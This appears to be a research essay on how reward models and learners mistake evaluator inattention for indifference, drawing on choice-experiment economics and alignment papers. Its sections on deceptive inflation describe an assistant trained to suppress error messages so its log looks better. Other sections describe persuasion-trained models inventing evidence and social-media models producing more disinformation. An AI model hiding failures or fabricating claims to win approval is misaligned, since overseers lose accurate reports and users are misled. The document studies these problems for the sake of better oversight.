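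Some methods work on the internal features of a reward model after training. *SteerRM* (2026) uses 500 pairs of answers with and without Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. It uses a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break down the reward model's internal activity into many separate features, then adjusts the ten that respond most strongly and consistently to the formatting. Results were comparable with 100 pairs, but 50 were too few. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses the same tool to find features that shift sharply when a change in wording reverses the model's preference.

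Consistency training applies a similar idea to prompts. Developers record a language model's answer to a plain question, then add an irrelevant cue, such as the user's wrong guess. They train the model to answer as it did without the cue. This doesn't require anyone to compare answers, but developers have to be sure that the cue is irrelevant. A user's mention of being a doctor, for instance, may be a good reason to answer differently. The training also preserves any mistakes in the original answer.

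### Measuring insensitivity

reWordBench (2025) makes 28 kinds of change to RewardBench's questions and answers and measures accuracy again. The changes should leave the meaning intact. Some are mechanical, such as adding quotation marks or putting spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typing errors or translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets particular subjects, for example by adding the comment "# bad" to every line of the better piece of code.

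Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark because the original data weren't public. With Gemma-2-9B-IT choosing between two answers, accuracy was 59.97% for the ordinary model, 64.68% for RRM and 72.71% for Crome. Crome still scored about 15 points lower than on RewardBench, while RRM scored about 18 points lower and the ordinary model about 21.

Not all the changes are harmless, since deleting a random word can alter the meaning. The benchmark also checks only whether the reward model still scores the better answer higher. If adding quotation marks raises both answers' scores by two points, the benchmark records no error, even though the model's scores are sensitive to quotation marks.

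Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, test whether reward models treat equally correct answers alike. The Ties part of their benchmark has 102 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score combines two tests:

1. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one.
2. The gap between the right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers.

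Suppose a reward model gives the right answers, red, green and violet, scores of 5, 4 and 3.5, and gives the wrong answer, brown, a 3. The model passes the first test but fails the second, because the right answers are spread over 1.5 points and violet scores only half a point more than brown. If brown scored 1, the model would pass both.

In the results published in 2025, the highest Ties score was 88.3, for a reward model that Malik and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-4.1 scored 85.4 as a judge and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.7, though both are now several generations old. Training data made a large difference. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 with one dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with the two combined.

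Language models used as judges may benefit from a coarse scale. Malik and colleagues noticed that judges rating answers from 1 to 10 often gave several answers the same score. A judge that gave every right answer a 10 and every wrong one a 1 would pass both tests, even if it couldn't tell a good essay from an excellent one. A high Ties score is also weak evidence of insensitivity to length or tone, because the right answers differ mainly in content.

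### Who decides what is irrelevant?

The evaluators' choices show only which answer they preferred, so Crome uses Gemini, rather than the overseer, to identify which attributes should count. If Gemini leaves out something the overseer cares about, the pairs labeled as ties can teach the reward model to ignore it.

An example from Srivastava and colleagues shows how easily this could happen. A user wants help diagnosing severe abdominal pain, and the losing answer begins "Sure, I can help you with that." The researchers suggest that a reward model might wrongly prefer this answer because it is polite, though a worried patient might care about politeness. The answer is also the only one of the two that mentions appendicitis, which would be a much better reason to prefer it.

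Human judgement doesn't remove the problem, because people can mistake an answer that looks good for one that is good. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a reader described a judge who can detect superficial appeal by studying answers carefully but still can't see their true quality. The reply was that ties from this judge would reduce the reward for superficial appeal but couldn't correct errors that remain after careful study.

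Selecting ties with large score differences, as both Crome and *Selective Tie Learning* do, increases the risk of false ties. A large difference may mean that the reward model is biased, but it may also mean that one answer is better. Suppose 5% of the candidate ties are false, and the model gives large score differences to 80% of the false ties and 20% of the true ones. Then 17% of the selected ties are false. Developers could ask the overseer to check a sample of the selected ties before training on them.

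Crome can also be wrong to label two off-topic answers as tied. For example, it might pair a question about baking bread with one answer that gives a recipe for poison and another that refuses to give one. Neither answer helps with the bread, but few overseers would call them equally good.

To see what such ties could do, suppose a reward model gives h points for harmlessness, whether or not an answer is on topic. For every ordinary pair in which a harmless answer beats a harmful one, the training data also contain r false ties between a harmless answer and a harmful one. If the answers differ in nothing else that affects the score, the loss is smallest when

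h = log(1 + 2/r)

With one false tie for every ten ordinary pairs, h is 3.0 and the model has a 95% chance of preferring the harmless answer. With one false tie for every ordinary pair, h falls to 1.1 and the chance falls to 75%. A reward model that checks relevance first would avoid this drop, because it could ignore harm in off-topic answers and still penalise it in the rest. But the same check would let it keep rewarding bullet points in relevant answers. Ties between off-topic answers are useful only if what the model learns from them carries over to ordinary answers, and what it learns from false ties can carry over in the same way.

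Crome's high Safety score on RewardBench suggests that false ties did little damage to how it rates answers to harmful requests. That score doesn't show whether the reward model still penalises harmful text in reply to a harmless question. Developers could avoid the problem by leaving out pairs in which only one answer is harmful, or by labelling the harmless answer as the winner.

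## When inattention is mistaken for indifference

Asking the overseer to check a sample of ties won't catch every false tie, because the overseer may miss the difference during the check too. Suppose an evaluator compares two summaries of medical research that are identical except that one cites a nonexistent study. The evaluator would care a great deal about this, but opens the references in only one comparison out of ten.

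Write a for the chance that the evaluator notices a feature, and w for the weight they give it when they do. If they don't notice it and nothing else differs, they pick at random. For a difference of size x,

P(better option wins) = a × σ(w × x) + (1 − a) × ½

With a = 0.1, w = 4 and one made-up study (x = 1), the accurate summary wins 0.1 × 98.2% + 0.9 × 50% = 54.8% of the time, which is a score difference of 0.19 in the Bradley-Terry model. The reward model therefore learns to deduct 0.19 points for a made-up study, although the evaluator would deduct 4 if they saw it. With 100 comparisons, developers might not detect even the smaller penalty, because the accurate summary would win about 55, give or take 5. They would need more than 800 comparisons for an 80% chance of distinguishing this evaluator from one who doesn't care.

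Another evaluator might read every reference and mind made-up studies only slightly, with a weight of 0.19. This evaluator also picks the accurate summary 54.8% of the time, so distinguishing the two evaluators requires a larger difference between the summaries, not more comparisons of the same kind. A difference 20 times larger is enough. If one summary cites 20 made-up studies, the attentive evaluator rejects it about 98% of the time. The inattentive one still opens the references in only one comparison out of ten, so it picks the accurate summary at most 10% + 45% = 55% of the time.

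This test assumes that the size of the difference doesn't draw attention to it. Twenty made-up titles might look odd enough to make anyone check, and then both evaluators would choose correctly. Testing intermediate sizes could help, because the attentive evaluator's success rate would climb steadily, to 72% with five made-up studies and 87% with ten, while the inattentive one's would stay at about 55% until the references began to look suspicious.

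The test also assumes that attention is all or nothing. In Merker and colleagues' formula for their robot arm, attention multiplies the weight, so someone who half attends to a feature acts as if they cared half as much. If attention works like that, behavior depends only on the product of attention and weight, and we can't tell the two evaluators apart, however large the difference. Opening a list of references is close to all or nothing, but attention to how near a robot comes to a person may be partial.

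Inattention can also show when the summaries differ in other ways. If the summary with one made-up study is otherwise 2 points better, the inattentive evaluator's choices imply a penalty of 0.58 points for the made-up study. If it is otherwise 2 points worse, they imply a penalty of only 0.12. The attentive evaluator's choices imply 0.19 in both cases. An implied penalty that changes with the summaries' other differences is therefore a warning sign of inattention, although it could also mean that the true reward isn't a simple sum.

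### Asking people what they ignored

Economists have studied this problem in choice experiments, which are surveys where people choose repeatedly between options described by a few attributes, such as train tickets with different fares and journey times. Comparing the weight people give an attribute with the weight they give price shows how much they would pay for it. Economists call disregarding an attribute "attribute non-attendance". It is "stated" if respondents report it themselves and "inferred" if researchers use a statistical model to detect it in their choices.

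For Hess (2014), in *Impact of unimportant attributes in stated choice surveys*, 916 rail travellers each made eight choices between three tickets. Besides fare and time, the tickets differed in whether they came with a reserved seat, free wifi and the flexibility to change trains. Hess then asked which of these last three attributes the travellers had ignored, and estimated what each group would pay:

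| Attribute | Said they ignored it | Would pay, if they said they considered it | Would pay, if they said they ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible ticket | 34% | £4.31 | £1.36 |
| Reserved seat | 30% | £5.67 | £1.11 |
| Free wifi | 66% | £5.02 | £1.00 |

All the amounts in the last column are significantly above zero, and several earlier studies had found the same pattern. Taking people at their word and recording a zero would have lowered the average value of wifi across all the travellers from about £2.40 to £1.70. But the £1.00 is an average, so most of these travellers may have cared a little about wifi, or a fifth of them may have cared as much as everyone else while the rest didn't care at all.

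Asking people why they ignored an attribute can help show whether they were indifferent to it. Alemu, Mørkbak and colleagues (2013) did this in *Attending to the Reasons for Attribute Non-attendance in Choice Experiments*. Some respondents had ignored an attribute because it made no difference to them, so a weight of zero was correct. Others said they had wanted to make choosing easier, but their choices showed that they hadn't ignored the attribute completely. The 2011 working paper of the same title also describes people who ignored attributes for protest-like reasons, which reveal nothing about their preferences. A developer who records all three groups as indifferent is right only about the first.

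*What are the consequences of ignoring attributes in choice experiments?* (Colombo, Hanley and Christie, 2011) argues that the fault lies in the survey question. The researchers held two-hour workshops about conservation plans for British habitats. The plans differed in their tax cost and in seven benefits, such as climate regulation and the protection of charismatic species. Participants could say that they had always, sometimes or never considered each attribute, and "sometimes" was the most common answer for five of the eight. Among people who answered "never", no attribute had a weight significantly different from zero. When the researchers merged "sometimes" with "never", most of the weights became significant.

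A yes-or-no question may therefore create much of the apparent unreliability, because people who sometimes considered an attribute have to pick one of two wrong answers. However, for each attribute, at most 15% of participants (66 people) answered "never". Each of them made only five choices, so the researchers could easily have missed a small weight these people gave to the attribute. The workshops also gave people far more time and information than someone rating AI answers usually gets.

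### Inferring it from choices

Lapses of attention often come from particular people, so developers can look for them without asking the evaluators. Suppose one evaluator in ten always opens the references and the others never do. As a group they still pick the accurate summary 54.8% of the time. But over ten such comparisons, an evaluator who checks has a 99% chance of picking it at least nine times, compared with 1% for one who doesn't. Developers can use this difference only if they record who made each choice.

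A latent-class model searches for such groups. In the standard version, which Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) describe in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, each class of people ignores a different combination of attributes. With five attributes there are 2⁵ = 32 classes. Everyone who attends to an attribute gives it the same weight, and everyone else gives it zero:

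P(one person's choices) = Σ over classes s of πₛ × (product over that person's choices of P(choice | weights in class s))

Here πₛ is the share of people in class s. Fitting the model means finding the weights and shares that make everyone's choices most likely. An attribute's rate of non-attendance is then the sum of the shares of all the classes that ignore it.

Earlier studies implied surprisingly high rates of inattention to cost, 90% of respondents in one and 61% in another. Hess and colleagues suspected that many of these people had considered the cost but cared less about it than average. If a model allows only two weights, zero and a single value shared by everyone else, such people may fit better in the zero group. Someone with a weight of 0.3 picks the better of two otherwise equal options 57% of the time. Over eight choices, they pick the better option 4.6 times on average, compared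 with 4 for someone who ignores the attribute.

In three datasets, Hess and colleagues found that when they let the model estimate both weights, neither was zero for most attributes. Letting weights vary continuously from person to person also substantially reduced the inferred non-attendance, in some cases to zero. So the model meant to identify who was ignoring an attribute had been classifying mild preferences as no preference.

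*Inferred vs stated attribute non-attendance in choice experiments* (Hole, Kolstad and Gyrd-Hansen, 2013) combines inferred and stated evidence. In the survey, 571 Norwegian doctors chose between medicines for an imaginary patient. Afterwards, 9% said they had ignored how well the medicines worked, and 26% said they had ignored their own experience with them. Hole and colleagues let each statement raise or lower the estimated probability that the doctor had attended to the attribute, rather than setting the attribute's weight to zero whenever a doctor said they had ignored it. This improved the model's fit, and doctors who said they had ignored an attribute were generally more likely to have done so.

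Hole and colleagues' model is close to the attention model above, except that it estimates attention for each doctor over the whole survey. They point out that nobody can estimate the probability that a doctor attends to an attribute whose weight is zero. Choices can prove that someone cares about something but can't prove indifference, which is the same ambiguity as with Merker and colleagues' robot arm and the vase far from Alice's route.

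### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Even a careful evaluator can't weigh a feature they don't see. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did. In one example, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can suppress error messages by adding an option to its command. If the log then contains no message about a program, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install it.

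To see what training would reward, suppose a successful installation is worth 6 points with or without the option, a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6, and no attempt 0. The installation works half the time. An evaluator who finds no message thinks a hidden failure and no attempt are equally likely, so they score the result at −3.

| What the assistant does | True average score | Average score as it looks to the evaluator |
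|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 0 | 1.5 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −3 |

The evaluator dislikes hidden errors more than visible ones, but their ratings train the assistant to hide errors. This would stop only if the evaluator thought that a missing message meant a hidden failure more than 83% of the time. An unseen feature does more damage here than in the attention model, where it had no effect, because the evaluator guesses at what they can't see and the assistant gains by making that guess too generous.

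Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They prove that, if the same events always produce the same log, training on such ratings can go wrong in only two ways. The proof starts from an identity:

apparent score = true score + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose the trained assistant's behaviour looks better to the evaluator than the best possible behaviour but is really worse. The evaluator must then either overestimate it more than the best behaviour, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call the second case overjustification, because the assistant sacrifices real value to make a good impression. In their example, the assistant installs a program whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds. A sceptical evaluator assumes that the assistant skipped the installation, so the assistant learns to print a long log that the evaluator would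 prefer not to read.

People sometimes misjudge what an AI system has done. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré also cite work from 2024 in which language models misled people into overrating answers and computer programs that they lacked the time or skill to check.

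Lang and Forré propose crediting an evaluator's feedback to what the evaluator believed had happened. They describe the belief as a list of features, each with a strength:

rating = Σ over features of weight × believed strength

Suppose a robot hand is only in front of a ball, but an evaluator believes it has grasped the ball and gives it 5 points. An ordinary reward learner credits the points to holding the hand in front of the ball, so the robot will do this again. A learner that accounts for what the evaluator believed credits them to grasping instead.

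This recovers every weight only if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across the ratings, much as ten ties had to have ten different mixes of features. If no evaluator suspects that an assistant has deleted a backup, the believed strength of "backup deleted" is zero in every rating, and nobody can tell from the ratings how much evaluators would mind a deletion.

Lang and colleagues tried a similar correction in four small simulated cases, where the learner knew exactly what the evaluator would believe after seeing each log. With the correction, the learner found the best behaviour in three cases, while ordinary training found it in none. They attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had used the option to hide errors. The ratings therefore determined only an average value for these two outcomes,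 and the learner still chose to hide errors.

Outside a simulation, nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about beliefs cause only small errors in the learned scores, provided that the ratings would determine those scores if the beliefs were known exactly. Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models to estimate what evaluators believe, but they haven't tested this.

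### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Mistakes from inattention aren't random, because they concentrate in comparisons where an important feature is hard to see, but developers often treat evaluators' mistakes as random noise and try to filter them out. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated evaluators with several kinds of patterned mistakes, including some who were more likely to err when two clips looked alike. They used the resulting choices to train simulated robots to walk or run, and applied a filter called RIME, which flags choices that disagree strongly with the reward model's predictions and reverses some of them.

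When 10% of the choices were wrong, the robots did worse with patterned mistakes than with random ones in 83% of cases. On one task, the average score fell from 575 with random mistakes to 326 with the most damaging pattern. Results varied a lot between the five training runs for each setting, so many of the differences could be due to chance. RIME, which uses a filter, often did worse than methods without one.

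Under the attention model, filtering could backfire. Suppose again that the summary with the made-up study is otherwise 2 points better. The inattentive evaluator picks the accurate summary only 20% of the time, so a reward model would give these choices a low probability. The evaluator had opened the references in 45% of them, compared with 1.5% of the other choices. A filter that discards or reverses low-probability choices would therefore remove much of the little evidence that the evaluator cares about made-up studies.

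Patterned mistakes can also be less harmful than random ones. Li and colleagues had AI models that can interpret images act as evaluators in a pole-balancing task. The smallest model chose wrongly 45.8% of the time, but the agent trained on its choices did far better than one trained with the same rate of random mistakes. The model mostly confused nearly identical images, where a wrong choice matters little. In a harder task, where a robot arm had to move a ball into a goal, even the largest model chose wrongly 29.6% of the time. The researchers note that the goal sometimes hides most of the ball, so an evaluator may overlook it. They didn't test human evaluators, so it isn't known how often people's mistakes follow these patterns.

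### Telling the cases apart

A learner that finds a weak preference, or none, needs to know whether the evaluator is indifferent, cares a little or wasn't paying attention. The attention model predicts how often each kind of evaluator would choose the accurate summary under different tests:

| Test | Indifferent | Attentive, weight 0.19 | Notices 10% of the time, weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One made-up study | 50% | 55% | 55% |
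| Twenty made-up studies | 50% | 98% | 55% |
| One made-up study, pointed out | 50% | 55% | 98% |

Varying the size of the difference identifies the evaluator who cares a little, but it doesn't do much to separate the inattentive evaluator from the indifferent one, whose results differ by only five percentage points. Developers also can't vary the size of the difference when a feature is either present or absent, such as a broken vase, unless they can include more than one. The method does guard against the common mistake of concluding from a tie between routes that take 60 and 61 minutes that a traveller is indifferent to time. Hess suspects that people in surveys sometimes ignore a fare or a journey time because the options hardly differ in it.

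The most direct test of inattention is to point out the feature and ask again, and a handful of comparisons may be enough. The developers could say that they couldn't find a study cited in one summary, then let the evaluator choose again. If the evaluator still calls a tie, they are probably indifferent, although they could be torn between the options. Mentioning a feature may suggest that it ought to matter. Developers could measure this effect by also pointing out something that clearly doesn't matter, such as the order of two equally relevant references. If evaluators begin to prefer one order, the wording of the prompt is creating preferences.

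Hess found little sign that drawing attention to one feature distorts judgements about the others. After the first eight choices, the travellers made six more in which the tickets no longer showed the attributes they said they had ignored. The values they placed on the remaining attributes changed in a few groups, but not in any consistent direction. The tickets had only five attributes, all familiar, so a long checklist of unfamiliar features might still be a burden.

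Asking evaluators for their reasons takes little effort, but they can't mention a made-up study they never noticed, so developers have to supply the list of features. The studies of non-attendance suggest how to word the question. Evaluators should be able to answer "sometimes", and those who ignored a feature should be able to say whether it didn't matter or they were simplifying. Developers could also ask for a ranking. Chalak, Abiad and Balcombe's *Joint use of attribute importance rankings and non-attendance data in choice experiments* (2016) describes a survey about food safety in Lebanon in which people could rank attributes by importance even when they had said they ignored several of them. Using the rankings and the statements together gave better estimates than using either alone. When someone said they had ignored an attribute, the researchers reduced its weight instead of setting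 it to zero, which would also be a sensible default for a reward learner.

A record of what evaluators looked at doesn't depend on their memory or honesty. Sandorf (2018), in *Did You Miss Something?*, measured how long people in an online survey stayed on the pages with two information videos. Anyone who left a page before its video could have finished didn't see all of it. These people were more likely to ignore every attribute except cost, mainly if they had left early from the video that explained the choices and attributes. Their choices also looked more random than other people's until the analysis allowed for ignored attributes, so what looked like general carelessness was inattention to particular attributes.

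Developers can record whether an evaluator opened the references or scrolled to the end of a log. If the evaluator didn't, a tie doesn't show how much they mind made-up studies or hidden errors. The comparison is still useful for the features they did see, and Sandorf likewise argues against discarding inattentive respondents altogether.

The opposite inference, that someone who looked at a feature also considered it, is much weaker. Chalak and colleagues mention eye-tracking research in which people who said they had ignored an attribute looked at it for about as long as people who said they had considered it. The first group may have considered the attribute, or looked at it and set it aside. Viewing records can therefore rule out that an evaluator was in a position to be indifferent to a feature, but can't confirm it.

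Unlike all these methods, expert re-checks don't require developers to suspect a particular feature, because an expert with enough time can compare two answers thoroughly and report any difference that seems important. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information, though they didn't try it. If developers already have pairs that differ in a suspect feature, they need only a few re-checks. With 20 pairs, an expert who always notices made-up studies and gives them a weight of 4 has a 99% chance of choosing the accurate summary at least 18 times, compared with about 0.1% for the inattentive evaluator.

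However, an expert may care about a difference more or less than the overseer does. A statistician might object strongly to a rounding error that a patient would think trivial. It is therefore safer to have experts find the differences, then show those differences to the original evaluators and ask them to choose again.

Rare features are harder to find this way. If 2% of pairs contain a made-up study, a random sample of 100 pairs has a 13% chance of containing none. Developers can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from comparisons that evaluators made quickly or without opening the references. But they should keep some of the sample random, because an evaluator can read every line of an answer and still not recognise a problem.

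## What an optimiser does with a feature it is told to ignore

If a feature has zero weight in an agent's reward, changing it doesn't directly affect the score, so the agent will change it whenever doing so raises the score in another way. Unlike a guest who ignores a vase, the agent will knock it off its shelf if that saves a step. Protecting the feature requires a penalty for changing it or a rule against doing so. Developers have no reason to add either for made-up studies if no evaluator or expert has noticed them.

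The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimising system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He compares this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which wishes come true exactly as worded. The values become extreme because features usually compete for time, money or space, so if taking a little from an omitted feature raises the score, taking more usually raises it further.

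### A fixed budget with one attribute left out

Suppose an AI research assistant has 20 hours of computing time to divide between searching for studies and checking references. Searching determines the summary's coverage, and checking determines its accuracy. Reaching level n in either takes 2ⁿ hours, so each extra point doubles the cost, and the lowest level, 0, takes one hour. The overseer's true score is coverage plus accuracy, but the reward counts only coverage. (Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses the same numbers for a world where happiness competes with beauty.)

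| Hours searching | Hours checking | Coverage (the reward) | Accuracy | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 12 | 8 | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 18 | 2 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 19 | 1 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The assistant starts with eight hours each on searching and checking. It first spends the four unused hours on searching, which the overseer would welcome. It then moves seven hours from checking to searching, which raises coverage by 0.66 points and lowers accuracy by 3 points. The overseer would have preferred ten hours on each, for a score of 6.64.

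*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, questions whether Russell's claim is obvious. It accepts that the claim is probably true when an agent pushes the rewarded variables to unusual values, but suggests that it might not hold when they only need to reach plausible ones. An assistant that needed a coverage of only 3.5 would finish searching after about 11 hours and have no reason to cut back on checking.

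A very small weight protects a feature barely more than a weight of zero. The evaluator who seldom opened the references taught the reward model a penalty of 0.19, less than 5% of the correct 4. If the reward gives accuracy the same fraction of its true weight, the assistant still does only the minimum one hour of checking. At 10% of the true weight, it checks for 1.8 hours and the true score is 5.05.

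Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* about objectives that reward everything people care about but weigh it wrongly. For any outcome where improving one attribute would require worsening another, some objective that rewards every attribute has its maximum there, however little people like that outcome. In their example, a restaurant agent rewarded for both meals served and customer satisfaction gives up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The proof shows that such objectives exist but does not establish how likely training is to produce one.

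### When optimisation lowers the true score

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when leaving something out of a robot's objective must end badly. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and the robot's objective rewards only some of them.

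"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its reward is at its lowest possible value there. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute and score higher.

The final state can still be an improvement. If the assistant had started with four hours on each task, the true score would have risen from 4 to 4.25. For the true score to fall below any level one cares to name, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require two conditions:

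1. Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or bad. Formally, for every level of utility, the affordable states with at least that utility form a compact set. (Affordable here means within the resource limit, ignoring the attributes' lowest values.)
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Strongly diminishing returns are one way to meet the first condition. The second condition depends on how bad the worst outcome can be. If accuracy could fall to −10, perhaps because the assistant could cite studies that actively mislead, the true score would end at −5.7. When both conditions hold, the result doesn't depend on how the robot optimises.

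The paper illustrates this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two because the others are harder to measure. The true score rises at first and then falls. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes they reward.

Neth objects that the theorem predicts harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that its first condition requires that things can get worse without limit. Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. An assistant that starts with eight hours on each task meets this condition, because its score starts at 6 and can't exceed 4.25 once accuracy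 reaches 0, but an assistant that starts with four hours on each doesn't. A developer can apply the test to a single feature by asking whether losing it entirely would outweigh everything the agent could gain in return.

These theorems describe where optimisation ends, but the path there can vary. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect objective can also produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by improvement. An error that adds the same constant to every score does no harm.

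The danger also grows with capability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a fixed objective about outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, although random or simple behaviour would be safe. Under these conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces good outcomes. Similarly, the overseer would do well to stop the assistant at 12 hours of searching, though it is harder to know when to stop if nobody is looking at the references.

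### Omitted features in language models

Experiments with language models show the same effect. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small language models to act as prosecutors in games based on trials at London's Old Bailey. Each game came with a fixed list of evidence, so another model could check for invented claims. The reward depended almost entirely on how far the prosecutor moved a simulated juror's belief. For one model facing a sceptical juror, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 and the number of invented claims from about one per game to more than six.

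Some honest strategies, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones. The most effective remedy the researchers tried combined guidance on acceptable strategies with penalties for bad ones. The penalties put the omitted feature back into the reward, so developers have to know what was omitted before they can use them.

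An omitted feature doesn't always get worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models to write social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. After training, one model's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with its earlier posts, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's posts won 52.4%, but the share containing disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Across all the tasks, which also included sales pitches and election messages, misleading or harmful content increased in 18 of 20 measurements.

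### The cost of each mistake

False indifference means recording that the overseer doesn't care about something when they do. The opposite mistake is to miss a true indifference, so that the objective rewards or protects something nobody cares about. In the budget example, suppose the overseer cares only about coverage but the reward also counts accuracy. The assistant spends ten hours on each task and reaches a coverage of 3.32, when it could have reached 4.25.

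| Mistake | Loss if accuracy can't go below 0 | Loss if accuracy can fall to −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding accuracy when the overseer doesn't care | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Ignoring accuracy when the overseer cares | 2.39 | 12.32 |

The first loss is small because half the hours still go to something the overseer wants. It would grow with the weight on the irrelevant feature, so a system trained on a reward model with a strong bias towards length could fill most of an answer with padding. The household robot takes six extra steps per trip if it misses the overseer's indifference to the carpet. If a system wrongly concludes that the overseer is indifferent to a feature, the loss can be as large as the feature's full value.

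How sure should a developer be before treating a feature as free to change? Let g be what the agent gains by using the feature freely, L the loss if the overseer does care, and p the probability that they care. Then

expected benefit = g − p × L

This is positive only if p is below g/L. With g = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is 1%. By breaking the vase, the household robot saves two steps compared with crossing the carpet but might lose 50 points, so the threshold is 4%. By pushing the box, it saves four steps over the long way round but might lose 5 points, so the threshold is 80%. The robot may therefore need much stronger evidence to break the vase than to push the box.

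g and L should describe how the agent will use the feature after training. An assistant that rarely had a reason during training to invent studies may have many reasons later. Errors also accumulate across features. If developers free 100 features, each with an independent 1% chance of mattering, there is a 63% chance that at least one matters. At g = 1 and L = 100, the developers break even on average, but they may well want a stricter threshold if the loss would be irreversible.

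### How much silence is enough

Often the only evidence of indifference is that nobody has objected. Suppose the overseer is equally likely to care or not, and that an overseer who cares would notice and object with probability q on each occasion. One who doesn't care never objects. After n silent occasions, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the overseer cares = (1 − q)ⁿ

A probability below 1% means odds below 1 to 99. If q is one half, the odds are 1 to 64 after six silent occasions and 1 to 128 after seven, so seven are enough.

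| Chance of noticing and objecting each time | Silent occasions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 458 |
| 0% | no number is enough |

The calculation assumes that the occasions are independent, but an overseer who has decided that references aren't worth opening will stay silent about made-up studies every time. If there is a 20% chance that an overseer who cares never looks, the odds that the overseer cares can't fall below 0.2, a probability of about 16.7%, however long the silence lasts. For that probability to fall to 1%, the chance that an overseer who cares never looks has to be below about 1%, so developers need good evidence that the overseer looks at the references at all.

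Asking directly is much faster. If an overseer who cares about the feature would say so 95% of the time when asked, one "I don't mind" lowers the probability that they care to 4.8%, and a second independent "I don't mind" lowers it to 0.25%.

### Inverse reward design

A designer may also leave out a feature because she never considered it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that will drive over dirt and grass. She doesn't mention lava because she doesn't expect any. A robot that takes her reward literally gives lava a weight of zero and drives through it.

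Their method, inverse reward design, asks which true rewards could have led Alice to write what she wrote. It assumes she probably chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) is proportional to e^(β × V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β is larger for a more careful designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. The exact calculation has to include every reward Alice could have written, so the researchers approximate it. One approximation applies inverse reinforcement learning to the training behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times.

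Without lava in training, every weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour. What Alice wrote is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot stays as uncertain about it as at the start. Likewise, if the household robot's training rooms had carpets but no vases, a zero weight on carpets is evidence that the designer doesn't mind dirt, but a zero weight on vases is no evidence of whether the designer cares about them.

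To account for this uncertainty, the robot samples several plausible rewards and picks the route with the best worst case. Suppose the sampled weights for a broken vase are −50, 0 and 50. The route through the vase has a worst case of 14 − 50 = −36, while the carpet route is worth 12, so the robot crosses the carpet.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point for each feature. If the designer had counted intact vases instead of broken ones, with the same three weights, the carpet route would have a worst case of 12 − 50 = −38, and the vase route would be worth 14. The robot would then break the vase to avoid the uncertainty. Measuring each feature as a change from the starting state removes the problem, because an intact vase then counts as no change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried measuring features against their average in training, which worked best in their tests, perhaps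 because the test maps resembled the training maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later extension, also lists comparison with baseline features as a way to plan cautiously.

In simulated grid worlds, the robot avoided lava that its designer had never mentioned. It did so even without a lava feature, using raw sensor readings that differed for lava. It did less well when the written reward relied on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The method then had to find a weighted sum of features that matched behaviour planned on already classified terrain, and also estimate the uncertainty in those weights.

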